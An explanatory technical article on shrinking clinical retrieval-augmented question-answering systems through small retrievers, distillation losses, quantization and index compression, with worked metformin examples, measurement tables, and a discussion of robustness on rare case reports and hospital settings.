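# Making clinical AI cheaper with small retrieval models and knowledge distillation, and how much robustness survives

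## How a clinical question-answering system works and how its parts are made smaller

A clinical question-answering system takes a medical question in ordinary language, searches a collection of guidelines, drug labels and journal articles, and writes an answer from what it finds. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant documents and a language model then answers from them. Newer systems repeat this process several times, splitting a question into steps, searching again, and checking a draft before anyone sees it. Each round takes computing time, and many of these systems send the question to a company's servers outside the hospital.

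Engineers can make a clinical question-answering system cheaper by shrinking its search component or by using knowledge distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). A good score on ordinary exam questions doesn't show whether the smaller system can still handle odd phrasing, unusual patients, outdated documents and dangerous requests. Much of the published evidence concerns open models from 2023 to 2025 with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model). The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable.

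### One question, from search to safety check

Suppose a doctor asks, "My patient has type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38. Can I start metformin?" Metformin is a common diabetes drug, and eGFR estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood. Under thresholds set in April 2016, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and does not recommend starting it between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already on the drug falls below 45, the doctor should reassess the benefits and risks. Starting is therefore not recommended for this patient, who might reasonably stay on metformin if already taking it. Before 2016, labels used blood creatinine, a cruder measure, and warned more broadly against the drug in kidney disease, and any archive that keeps older documents also contains that advice.

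The retriever runs first and picks passages from the archive. A sparse retriever such as BM25 matches words, so it handles exact drug names well but can miss a passage about kidney disease when the question says "renal impairment". A dense retriever uses an embedding model to turn every passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, ahead of time. It then turns the question into a vector too and picks the passages whose vectors are closest. For the metformin question, it might return the FDA notice, a 2012 label and a paper on lactic acidosis, the rare and sometimes fatal complication that prompted the warnings.

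A reranker then reorders these candidates. It reads the question and one passage together, so it can distinguish a passage about starting metformin from one about stopping it. This takes longer per passage because the reranker can't start processing a passage until it has the question.

The generator is the language model that writes the answer. It first reads the instructions, question and passages all at once (the prefill stage), then writes the answer one token, or word piece, at a time (the decode stage). As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion operations per token.

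The last step is a safety check, in which a guard model or a second call to the generator tests whether the draft's thresholds match the retrieved text and whether the system should answer at all. A small guard that reads only the question and the draft needs little compute, but rereading all the evidence with a model as large as the generator takes about as much compute as the first reading did.

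*RAGMark* (2026) reports measurements of the stages before the safety check, using general-knowledge questions and A100 graphics cards. The generator was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and the retriever returned ten passages. The second column shows measurements with a reranker that passed only the best few passages to the generator.

| Stage | Without reranker (ms) | With reranker (ms) |
|---|---|---|
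| Turning the question into a vector | 7 | 7 |
| Searching 9.2 million passages | 27 | 27 |
| Reranking | none | 24 |
| Generator reads the text | 322 | 165 |
| Generator writes the answer | 204 | 128 |
| Sum | 560 | 351 |

The generator accounts for 94% of the time in the first column, so a smaller retriever can save very little time in a setup like this one. It can still save memory. Replacing a large embedding model with a small one that produces shorter vectors shrank the searchable index from 37.6 GB to 13.9 GB. Adding 24 milliseconds of reranking before generation shortened generation by more than 200 milliseconds and cut the energy used on the main card from 158 to 76 joules.

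These proportions shift with the workload. *Cache-Craft* (2025) describes a commercial RAG system in which prompts averaged about 30,000 tokens and answers 600, and reading the prompt took a 70-billion-parameter model 55% of the time. Planning the search can take much longer than reading or writing. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieval took 0.03 seconds per question, 0.88 seconds with a reranker, and 16.7 seconds once a language model first split the question into parts.

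That last figure matters for medical agents, which are systems that choose their own next step. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on its actions. In a text-only system, most of these are further calls to the same generator. An agent that looks up the patient's eGFR, searches, drafts, finds that its source dates from 2012 and searches again has called the generator four or five times. The record of these steps is called a trajectory, and a student model can train on trajectories as well as on finished answers.

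### Why hospitals want small models

Restrictions on patient data often determine which models a hospital can use. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland does not let patient data go to outside services, so Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, could test only models that ran on the hospital's own server, which had three older graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. The six open models they chose, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, were adequate for finding a planted fact in a letter but not for clinical decision support.

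Large models can also be slow. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* reports that, on a single A100 card, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 seconds per clinical note and Llama 3.3 70B took 691 seconds. The 70B model took 23 seconds on a cloud platform, so the single-card run was probably slow because the model's weights did not fit on the card.

The same benchmark prices GPT-4o, a cloud model, at 1.5 cents per note and lists local models as free, but this leaves out the cost of machines, electricity and staff. A German university hospital that runs its own model for 322 users found all three demanding, according to *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*. A local model also lets the hospital control the version, so it can keep running the one it validated, an advantage that price comparisons rarely include.

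### Distillation and its three losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Distillation methods differ mainly in the loss they use. Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, x for the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of an answer.

The simplest loss is cross-entropy on text the teacher generated. Kim and Rush (2016) describe this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They train a teacher, run it on the training inputs, and train the student to predict the teacher's text token by token.

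text loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

This method, called response-based distillation, needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher is a closed model behind a paid interface. But one text reflects only a small part of what the teacher has learned. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the best translation accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

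The second loss uses the probabilities themselves. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of a model's knowledge lies in how it ranks the wrong answers: a photograph of a BMW is unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, yet far likelier to pass for that than for a carrot. Those probabilities are often tiny, so they softened them with a temperature T. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores a model gives the options, then

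pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and a higher T flattens the distribution. The student, softened in the same way, then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Some papers write this loss as cross-entropy against the soft probabilities. It equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so minimizing one also minimizes the other. Softening shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied this loss by T² before adding ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels. They gave the true-label loss a considerably lower weight.

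The third loss changes who writes the training text. In on-policy distillation the student drafts an answer, and at each position the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, given the student's draft so far. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, with student and teacher swapped. In the token-by-token form that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use, it is the average over positions of

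KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat the source of the training text and the direction of the divergence as separate choices, and each has its own rationale. Training on student-written text gives the student practice at continuing sentences that contain its own mistakes. Without that practice, small errors accumulate, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argue for reversing the divergence because a small model can't reproduce everything a large one might write. If forward KL makes it try, it ends up giving probability to text that the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's main answers.

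A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. The metformin question now has three options, which are not to start (A), to start at a reduced dose (B), or to start at the full dose (C). Two student models each assign a probability of 0.60 to A, the correct answer.

| | A | B | C | Text loss | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | | |
| Student 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
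| Student 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the teacher's text is "A", the text loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for both. Yet Student 1 gives the most dangerous option three times the probability that Student 2 does. Both KL losses pick this up. For Student 1, the largest term in the forward direction comes from option B, which the student underrates: 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.23. In the reverse direction it comes from option C, which the student overrates: 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) = 0.54. (The table uses T = 1. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities soften to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, and Student 1's forward KL is 0.11, or 0.43 after multiplying by T².)

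A weakness of reverse KL, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes, is that it does not push the student to learn answers the student never produces. In medicine, those could include a caveat that the teacher adds only one time in twenty.

Distillation requires running the teacher over the training data, and *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) points out that for text-based distillation this step can account for most of the computation. Song and Zheng describe cases in which a stronger teacher produced a weaker student because the gap between them was too wide for the student's size and training budget. They also warn that a capable teacher can give bad guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake. The two KL losses need the teacher's probabilities and normally a shared token vocabulary, which rules out many closed models.

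### Quantization, pruning and LoRA

Distillation trains a separate, smaller model. Quantization keeps the same model and stores its weights with fewer bits. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so the software divides the weights into blocks, gives each block its own scale, and rounds every weight to the nearest available step. The arithmetic for an 8-billion-parameter model is short:

- 16 bits (FP16) is 2 bytes per weight, so 8 billion × 2 = 16 GB
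- 8 bits (INT8) is 1 byte per weight, or 8 GB
- 4 bits (INT4) is half a byte per weight, or 4 GB, plus a little for the block scales

These figures cover the weights alone. *RAGMark* lists 17.6 GB for the 8-billion-parameter generator by itself and 25.5 GB with ten passages and part of the search index on the same GPU. Quantizing the generator doesn't shrink the index, which must be compressed separately.

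Old hardware can undo the memory saved by storing weights in fewer bits. The Lausanne cards could not handle the 16-bit format some of the models used, so the software expanded those weights to 32 bits. At that precision, a 24-billion-parameter model takes 96 GB. The three cards had 72 GB in total, so the software moved the rest into slower system memory.

The way a method rounds a model's weights matters, as well as how far it rounds them. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two common methods that need no retraining. GPTQ adjusts the rounding to keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses sample inputs to find the most important channels and rescales them to reduce rounding error. Other methods also compress the intermediate results that a model holds in memory while it processes and generates text, which helps most with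 long prompts.

Pruning removes the weights, or whole components, that rank lowest on some measure of importance. Removing half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would in principle halve its memory use from 16 GB to 8 GB. But pruning individual weights sets them to zero, which saves memory only if the software stores the result in a compact format. Removing entire layers or attention heads saves memory directly.

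LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes training cheaper but leaves the finished model the same size. It freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each large weight matrix, then adds the pair's product to the large matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a pair measuring 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096 has about 131,000, under 1% as many. Developers often use LoRA to train the student during distillation, then quantize the result.

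### What robustness means in medicine

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliability, or giving consistent and dependable answers, from robustness, or maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight kinds of change in 274 studies, including noisy inputs, missing data, wrong training labels and deliberate attacks. For a system that answers questions in text, it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

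Changed wording is the mildest change. A doctor may write "Glucophage", a brand name for metformin, or misspell the drug's name, and the answer should stay the same. Unfamiliar cases are harder, such as a patient with a rare metabolic disease or notes from a hospital whose abbreviations weren't in the training data. The right answer may be different in these cases, and the system has to work it out or indicate that it can't.

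Misleading evidence is wrong information in the model's input. For example, the retriever returns the outdated 2012 label, or the doctor mentions that a colleague said metformin is fine down to an eGFR of 20. A robust generator flags the conflict or follows the current rule. Harmful requests are those the system should refuse, such as a question about how to poison someone with a prescription drug. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. A model that refuses everything scores 0%, so this rate is of little use without the share of legitimate questions the model also refuses.

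Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. A student model could handle any spelling of metformin and still copy whatever is on the 2012 label. The tests also vary in realism. Of the 33 studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed, only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in clinical practice; most of the rest relied on deceptive inputs that a working clinician would have no reason to type. This is a serious limitation for a tool on a hospital ward, but a smaller one for a public chatbot, because some of its users will try such inputs.

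### Against the teacher, or against itself

Studies of small models often conflate two comparisons. The first is between the student and its teacher, and it measures what a hospital loses by replacing the large model. The second is between the student and the same small model before distillation, and it measures the effect of the training. A quantized or pruned model has only one original, so the two comparisons are the same. With distillation they can give different results, as these invented figures show.

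| Invented figures | Correct answers | Correct despite misleading evidence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85% | 70% | 12% |
| Small model before distillation | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Same small model after distillation | 76% | 62% | 9% |

This student handles misleading evidence worse than its teacher but responds more safely to harmful requests. Compared with the same small model before distillation, it handles misleading evidence better but is less safe. A paper could therefore use the same three models and tests to claim that distillation improved safety or damaged it, depending on which comparison it reported. The teacher is the right baseline for a hospital choosing between the large model and the small one. A developer deciding whether to distill at all needs to compare the student with the small model before training, and ideally also with a copy trained on ordinary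 human-labelled data. Without that copy, the developer cannot tell whether the teacher or the extra training caused the change.

A quantized model can also be compared with a different, unquantized model that takes up about the same memory. Lu and colleagues compared quantized versions of a 13-billion-parameter model with an unquantized 7-billion-parameter one. By the arithmetic above, 13 billion weights at 8 bits take 13 GB and 7 billion at 16 bits take 14 GB, so a hospital with one modest graphics card has to choose between them.

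The way a paper states a change can also mislead. In the table, correct answers rise from 60% to 76% after distillation. This can be reported as a gain of 16 percentage points, a relative gain of 27%, or a 40% cut in errors (from 40 wrong answers per hundred to 24). A paper could also say that the student retains 89% of its teacher's accuracy, because the student scores 76% and the teacher 85%. But if the questions have four options, guessing alone scores 25%, and the student retains 85% of the teacher's margin above chance (51 of 60 points).

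The same percentage-point increase is a larger relative increase when the starting rate is low, and attack success rates often start low. A rise from 5% to 9% is an increase of four percentage points, or 80% in relative terms. On a test of 100 harmful requests, this means the model answers four more that it should have refused.

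## Distilling a large retrieval model into a compact one

A retriever has to encode every passage in the archive before anyone can search, and a hospital that keeps its questions in-house has to run it on its own machines. These demands make a smaller model useful, even though the retriever accounts for only a few percent of the time in a pipeline like the one *RAGMark* measured. In *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers*, Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) distilled Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open embedding model with 8 billion parameters, into two much smaller models. The students were Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from the teacher's family, and E5-large-v2, an older model from a different family.

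### From scores to a training signal

For each training question, the researchers collected 32 candidate documents. One was labeled relevant, and the other 31 were the documents without that label that best matched the question's wording according to TF-IDF, a word-counting method related to BM25. The teacher turned the question and documents into vectors and scored each document by its cosine similarity to the question, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The student scored the same documents with its own vectors. Training compared only the scores, so the two models' vectors could have different numbers of dimensions.

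If s₁ to s₃₂ are the student's scores and t₁ to t₃₂ the teacher's, then rᵢ = sᵢ − tᵢ is the student's deviation on document i, and r̄ is its average deviation.

loss = (1/32) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Because of the r̄, the formula does not penalize a student that scores every document 0.1 too high, since its ranking is unaffected. The formula is equivalent, up to a factor of two, to PairMSE, an existing loss that compares the student's score gap between each pair of documents with the teacher's.

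Here are some invented scores for three passages on the metformin question.

| Passage | Teacher | Student | Deviation | Deviation minus average (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA notice, 2016 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Drug label, 2012 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Paper on lactic acidosis | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

This student ranks the outdated label first. Its loss is (0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²)/3 = 0.012, and reducing that loss raises the notice's score relative to the other two. But the formula doesn't include which passage is correct, so if the teacher had ranked the 2012 label first, the student would have learned the same mistake.

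### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar collections

The 8,899 training questions came from three collections in BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests: SciFact (scientific claims), NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) and FiQA (finance). The researchers trained with LoRA, which did not change each student's size or running cost. They tested the students on different questions from the same three collections and on five collections not used in training.

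They measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. A relevant document counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth, and the score is the total divided by the highest total possible.

| nDCG@10 | Three target collections | Five excluded collections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B before training | 0.506 | 0.575 |
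| Trained on labels only | 0.505 | 0.534 |
| Distilled from Qwen 8B | 0.524 | 0.587 |
| Distilled from two teachers | 0.540 | 0.586 |
| E5-large before training | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| Trained on labels only | 0.501 | 0.483 |
| Distilled from Qwen 8B | 0.518 | 0.544 |
| Distilled from two teachers | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Teacher, Qwen 8B | 0.602 | 0.631 |

With one teacher, both students gained 0.018 on the target collections. If every question had a single relevant document, this gain would be like moving that document from second place to first on one question in twenty. It closes 19% of the gap to the teacher for Qwen and 18% for E5, so a hospital that replaced the teacher with either student would still lose most of the large model's advantage.

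The collections excluded from training test robustness to unfamiliar material. E5 gained 0.064 on them, more than on the collections it trained on. Most of that gain remained when the researchers replaced the training questions with general web searches, so E5 probably became a better retriever overall. Qwen gained only 0.012, and 60% of that came from one collection with 49 questions.

The label-only students were trained without teacher scores to separate the labelled document from the other candidates. They gained almost nothing on the target collections, and Qwen lost 0.041 on the excluded collections.

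The larger gains with two teachers are hard to interpret. The researchers averaged the Qwen teacher's scores with those of NV-Embed-v2, whose developers had already fine-tuned it on the training portions of all three target collections. Its scores may reflect labels it saw then, whereas no off-the-shelf teacher would have seen labels from a hospital's private archive. On the excluded collections, the second teacher changed the results by only 0.001, although NV-Embed-v2 had trained on one of those too. The single-teacher results may have a milder version of the same problem, because Qwen's developers have published only part of its training data.

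On the same graphics card, the Qwen student encodes questions 3.3 times faster than the teacher, and the E5 student 9.2 times faster. Users wouldn't notice the difference on a fast server, but it matters more on weak hardware or when a hospital has to re-encode its whole archive.

### Which candidates to train on

PairMSE's gain over label-only training shrank when the teacher also chose the candidate documents, falling from 0.018 to 0.006 for Qwen. Dubovikov and colleagues replaced the 31 word-matched documents with the ones the teacher scored highest, which are harder to tell apart from the relevant document. They first removed every document with a relevance label, and any document scoring above 95% of the labelled document's score, since it might be relevant too.

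Splitting the loss into two parts shows why. For one question, let σₛ and σₜ be the standard deviations of the student's and teacher's scores, and let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of scores.

loss = (σₛ − σₜ)² + 2σₛσₜ(1 − ρ)

The first term compares the spread of the scores, and the second compares their pattern. The wrong documents that the teacher scores highest all get similar scores, so σₜ is only about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the word-matched candidates. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to squeeze the student's scores together, which doesn't improve the ranking. The spread of Qwen's scores shrank to about a third of its original size. Training on the correlation alone raised the gains to 0.030 for Qwen and 0.037 for E5.

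On these harder candidates, however, labels did as well as the teacher's scores. Standard label-only training gained 0.033 for Qwen and 0.023 for E5. The correlation loss, with a target of 1 for the labelled document and 0 for the rest, gained 0.034 for Qwen and 0.040 for E5. So the teacher helped here mainly by finding useful wrong answers, and its exact scores added little.

Hospitals rarely have relevance labels for their own documents, but the study also found gains without any labels. Training on the teacher's 32 highest-scoring documents improved Qwen by 0.025 and E5 by 0.033. This approach requires realistic questions about the archive being searched, because the students trained on general web searches gained nothing on the target collections.

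### A reranker that learns from its own rankings

Those experiments fixed the candidates and their scores before training began. Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, used on-policy distillation to shrink a reranker from 4 billion parameters to 1.2 billion. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task.

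The student scores each candidate document and then draws a ranking at random. It picks the first document with probabilities given by a softmax over the scores, removes it, picks the second from the remainder, and so on. The probability of a complete ranking π is the product of these choices:

P(π) = Πₘ exp(score of the document in place m) / Σ exp(scores of the documents not yet placed)

The student samples eight rankings per question. The reward for each ranking is its nDCG@6 (the same measure over six places), with the teacher's scores for the documents used as relevance grades. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives an advantage A. The main part of the loss is −A log P(π), which makes rankings with above-average rewards more likely. The full loss also has a reverse KL term and a small bonus for variety, but removing either made little difference.

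The table compares the student with its teacher and with its earlier self.

| nDCG@6 | Small model before | 4B teacher | Small model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation questions (9,861) | 0.697 | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Eleven unfamiliar collections | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.767 |
| NFCorpus | 0.635 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.870 | 0.915 | 0.897 |
| SciFact | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.835 |
| LitSearch | 0.982 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

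The last four rows are among the eleven unfamiliar collections. The teacher, which had first gone through its own reinforcement learning, performed very poorly on LitSearch, a test of searching for scientific papers. The small model already scored 0.982 on LitSearch before distillation and remained strong afterward, although the paper describes the student as repairing the teacher's failure. On the two medical collections, NFCorpus and TREC-COVID, the student improved on its scores from before distillation but stayed slightly behind the teacher.

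Prabhakar and colleagues also trained a student by ordinary distillation on fixed examples. It scored almost the same as the on-policy student on the validation questions (0.761 against 0.762) but 0.046 lower on the unfamiliar collections. In a test on 115 further tasks, the gap was smaller, at about 0.022. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

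Mean delay per question fell from 27.0 milliseconds for the teacher to 9.2 for the student, and the 95th-percentile delay fell from 41.8 to 10.0. Distilling the student took under five hours on one H200 graphics card. Preparing the teacher took almost four days on two of the same cards, about 97% of the project's reported computing time.

### ModernBERT with a ColBERT reranker

A hospital can also start with a small model and skip the large teacher. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (Martínez Rivera and Menolascina, 2025) combines a 149-million-parameter retriever, ModernBERT, with a reranker, ColBERTv2, to search a million PubMed passages. ModernBERT represents each passage as a single vector and finds 20 candidates. ColBERTv2 keeps one vector per token. For each token in the question, it finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up those similarities to score the passage. This retains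 more detail than a single vector and takes less computing than a reranker that reads the question and passage together. The best five passages go to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

ModernBERT and ColBERT can work against each other. Before fine-tuning, the pair averaged 41.4% accuracy on MIRAGE, a set of five medical question-answering tests. Fine-tuning both models on randomly chosen wrong passages lowered this to 40.3%, and using wrong passages picked by BM25 lowered it to 40.8%. The best version, at 44.5%, came from first training ModernBERT to tell each question's passage from those belonging to other questions, then training ColBERT on the wrong passages that ModernBERT ranked highest.

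They conclude that the retriever and reranker have to be trained as a pair, but their detailed results support a weaker claim. ModernBERT alone, trained in the best way, reached 43.6%, and adding ColBERT raised that by less than a point. In a variant with a different similarity measure, adding a ColBERT trained on ModernBERT's mistakes lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 43.7%. The standard errors reported for the five tests imply an error of roughly 0.7 points on each average, so most of these differences could be due to chance, as could the pair's lead over MedCPT, an established biomedical retriever that scored 44.4%.

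ModernBERT encodes a passage in 0.80 milliseconds, compared with 6.16 for MedCPT, so encoding an archive of 9.5 million passages takes about 2 hours instead of 16. However, each search is slower, taking 58 milliseconds with reranking, compared with 27 for MedCPT.

### Fitting the index on a laptop

A smaller encoder still leaves millions of vectors to store. *CUBO* (Astrino, 2026) describes a system designed for laptops with 16 GB of memory. The system splits a 10 GB document archive into about 9.5 million distinct passages and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, these vectors would not fit in the laptop's memory.

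CUBO compresses the vectors by product quantization, which *Jointly Optimizing Query Encoder and Product Quantization to Improve Retrieval Performance* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The software cuts each vector into 8 slices of 96 numbers. For each slice position, it groups similar slices from across the archive and keeps 256 typical ones, called centroids. It then replaces each slice with the number of its nearest centroid, which fits in one byte because there are only 256 possibilities.

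- Uncompressed: 768 × 4 bytes = 3,072 bytes per vector, and 9.5 million × 3,072 bytes = 29.2 GB
- Compressed: 8 × 1 byte = 8 bytes per vector, and 9.5 million × 8 bytes = 76 MB
- Centroids: 8 × 256 × 96 × 4 bytes = 0.8 MB, stored once

The vectors shrink by a factor of 384. With document identifiers and other search structures, the complete index takes up between 150 and 200 MB. Searching also takes less computation, because the software compares each slice of the question's vector with the 256 centroids for that position, stores the 2,048 results in a table, and scores any passage by adding eight entries.

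The codes are less precise than the original vectors. On average, about 37,000 of the 9.5 million passages share each centroid at a given position, so passages that differ in a small but important way can end up with the same code. The retriever may then leave the right passage out of its candidates, which lowers recall (the share of relevant documents it finds). A reranker can't recover that passage because it only reorders the candidates it receives.

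Mild compression seems to reduce retrieval quality very little. *Atlas* (2022) reports shrinking a Wikipedia index from 49 GB to 4 GB with a negligible drop in retrieval precision, and *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) reports a reduction from 13.5 GB to 840 MB with a drop of under 1%. In *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026), storing each number in 4 bits instead of using product quantization saved 81% to 86% of the space with no average loss.

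Compression may reduce retrieval accuracy more on biomedical text than on other text. In *Injecting Domain Adaptation with Learning-to-hash for Effective and Efficient Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, Thakur, Reimers and Lin (2022) compressed the 768-number vectors of TAS-B, a 2021 retriever, and tested it on the BEIR benchmark. The table gives the nDCG@10 scores, including those for the biomedical collection BioASQ, and the space that 9.5 million such vectors would need.

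| Storage method | Bytes per vector | 9.5 million vectors | BEIR average | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 3,072 | 29.2 GB | 0.415 | 0.383 |
| 8 bits per number | 768 | 7.3 GB | 0.407 | 0.357 |
| Product quantization | 96 | 0.9 GB | 0.361 | 0.253 |
| Product quantization with joint training | 96 | 0.9 GB | 0.402 | 0.326 |
| Joint training adapted to each collection | 96 | 0.9 GB | 0.435 | 0.384 |
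| Uncompressed, adapted to each collection | 3,072 | 29.2 GB | 0.459 | 0.442 |

Standard product quantization at 96 bytes lowered the average score by 13% and the BioASQ score by 34%. Joint training, which Zhan and colleagues introduced, recovers much of this loss by adjusting the question encoder and the centroids together so that relevant passages rank higher. The adapted versions add another round of distillation, in which a language model writes questions about each collection's passages and a reranker, acting as teacher, scores the candidates. On BioASQ, this raised the compressed retriever's score to the level of the uncompressed one before adaptation. But an uncompressed retriever with the same adaptation scored 0.058 higher.

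CUBO stores a twelfth as many bytes per vector and uses no joint training, yet Astrino reports almost no loss. In one table, recall over the first ten results falls from 0.78 to 0.76. In another, based on 100 SciFact questions, it rises from 0.543 to 0.555, a difference of about one question. SciFact has only 5,183 documents, too few to test how well 8-byte codes separate 9.5 million passages. The complete system scored 0.399 nDCG@10 on SciFact, below plain BM25's 0.550, and the paper's bibliography still contains placeholder entries. The storage arithmetic is sound, but the accuracy figures need independent confirmation.

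Small models matter most on the laptop, where the Qwen teacher's weights alone would fill the memory. Even with CUBO's 300-million-parameter encoder, encoding the question takes half of the 185 milliseconds of a typical search. Adding a reranker raises the total to about 2 seconds, so CUBO leaves it off by default. Longer codes might be a better use of the hardware, because at 96 bytes per vector they would take 0.9 GB, and CUBO already reads them from disk.

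## Small retrievers on rare cases, negated claims and hospital notes

Most of the collections described so far pair a short question with an abstract, but a doctor with an unusual patient has a long, untidy history and wants the one published case that resembles it. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested 15 retrievers on this task, using 639 clinical questions that standard guidelines do not cover. BM25, which only matches words, beat 10 of the 14 dense retrievers, including several trained on medical text.

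### Finding one case report among 53,617

Case reports describe individual patients with unusual illnesses or treatments. Lee and colleagues gathered 53,617 of them from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. They drew 1,500 from the rarely cited ones and used GPT-5.2 to extract the patient's history, the obstacles to standard care and the unusual step the doctors took. Each question gives the history up to that step and asks what to do next. In one, a woman in her seventies is bleeding from swollen veins around the rectum. A clot in the portal vein and fluid in the abdomen rule out the usual procedures, and the answer is to puncture the vein directly through an opening in the pelvis.

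Another model, Claude 4 Opus, then disguised the questions by changing ages, swapping medical terms for synonyms and adding unrelated illnesses. Eight physicians rated the results, and the benchmark includes only the questions they found realistic and correctly answered. Questions average 481 tokens and reports average 2,730.

The retriever has to find the one report behind each question, so Recall@10 is the share of questions for which that report appears in the first ten results.

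| Retriever | Parameters | Right report first | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 56.0% | 79.3% |
| BGE-small | 33 million | 45.4% | 72.8% |
| BGE-base | 109 million | 53.8% | 82.0% |
| BGE-large | 335 million | 64.3% | 87.5% |
| MedEmbed-small | 33 million | 37.9% | 69.5% |
| MedEmbed-base | 109 million | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| MedEmbed-large | 335 million | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| MedCPT | 109 million | 20.8% | 51.3% |

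BGE is a general-purpose model family, and MedEmbed is a medical one in the same three sizes. Larger models did better within each family, but medical training gave no advantage. MedEmbed trailed BGE by 3.3, 5.0 and 7.1 points of Recall@10, from smallest size to largest. With 639 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so BM25 and BGE-base are roughly level.

The test design probably favors BM25. Each question is a long, disguised retelling of one published case report that still contains many of the report's drug names and procedures. A real patient's notes would share less wording with the published case.

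MedCPT's 51.3% is suspiciously low. Its developers trained it on PubMed's search logs, a total of 255 million clicks according to *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026). Each click pairs a search with the article the user opened. Training moves the vectors for that pair closer together and moves the search's vector away from those of other articles. People type short searches into PubMed, so a 481-token case history is unlike the searches MedCPT was trained on.

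A simpler explanation may be that Lee and colleagues used the wrong MedCPT encoder for the case reports. MedCPT has one encoder for queries and another for articles, and they list only the query encoder. If they used it for the case reports too, the score understates MedCPT's performance. This is plausible because MedCPT did about as well as BGE-base in another study. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, eight retrieved passages per question from PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts. It answered 67.9% correctly with MedCPT, 68.7% with BGE-base and 61.3% with BM25.

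On the case reports, reordering the first 100 results with MedCPT's companion reranker raised BGE-small's Recall@10 by a tenth, to about 80%, but barely changed BGE-large's. A general-purpose reranker from the BGE family lowered Recall@10 for every dense retriever, and cut BGE-large's by 39%. A hospital should therefore test a reranker on its own questions before adding it.

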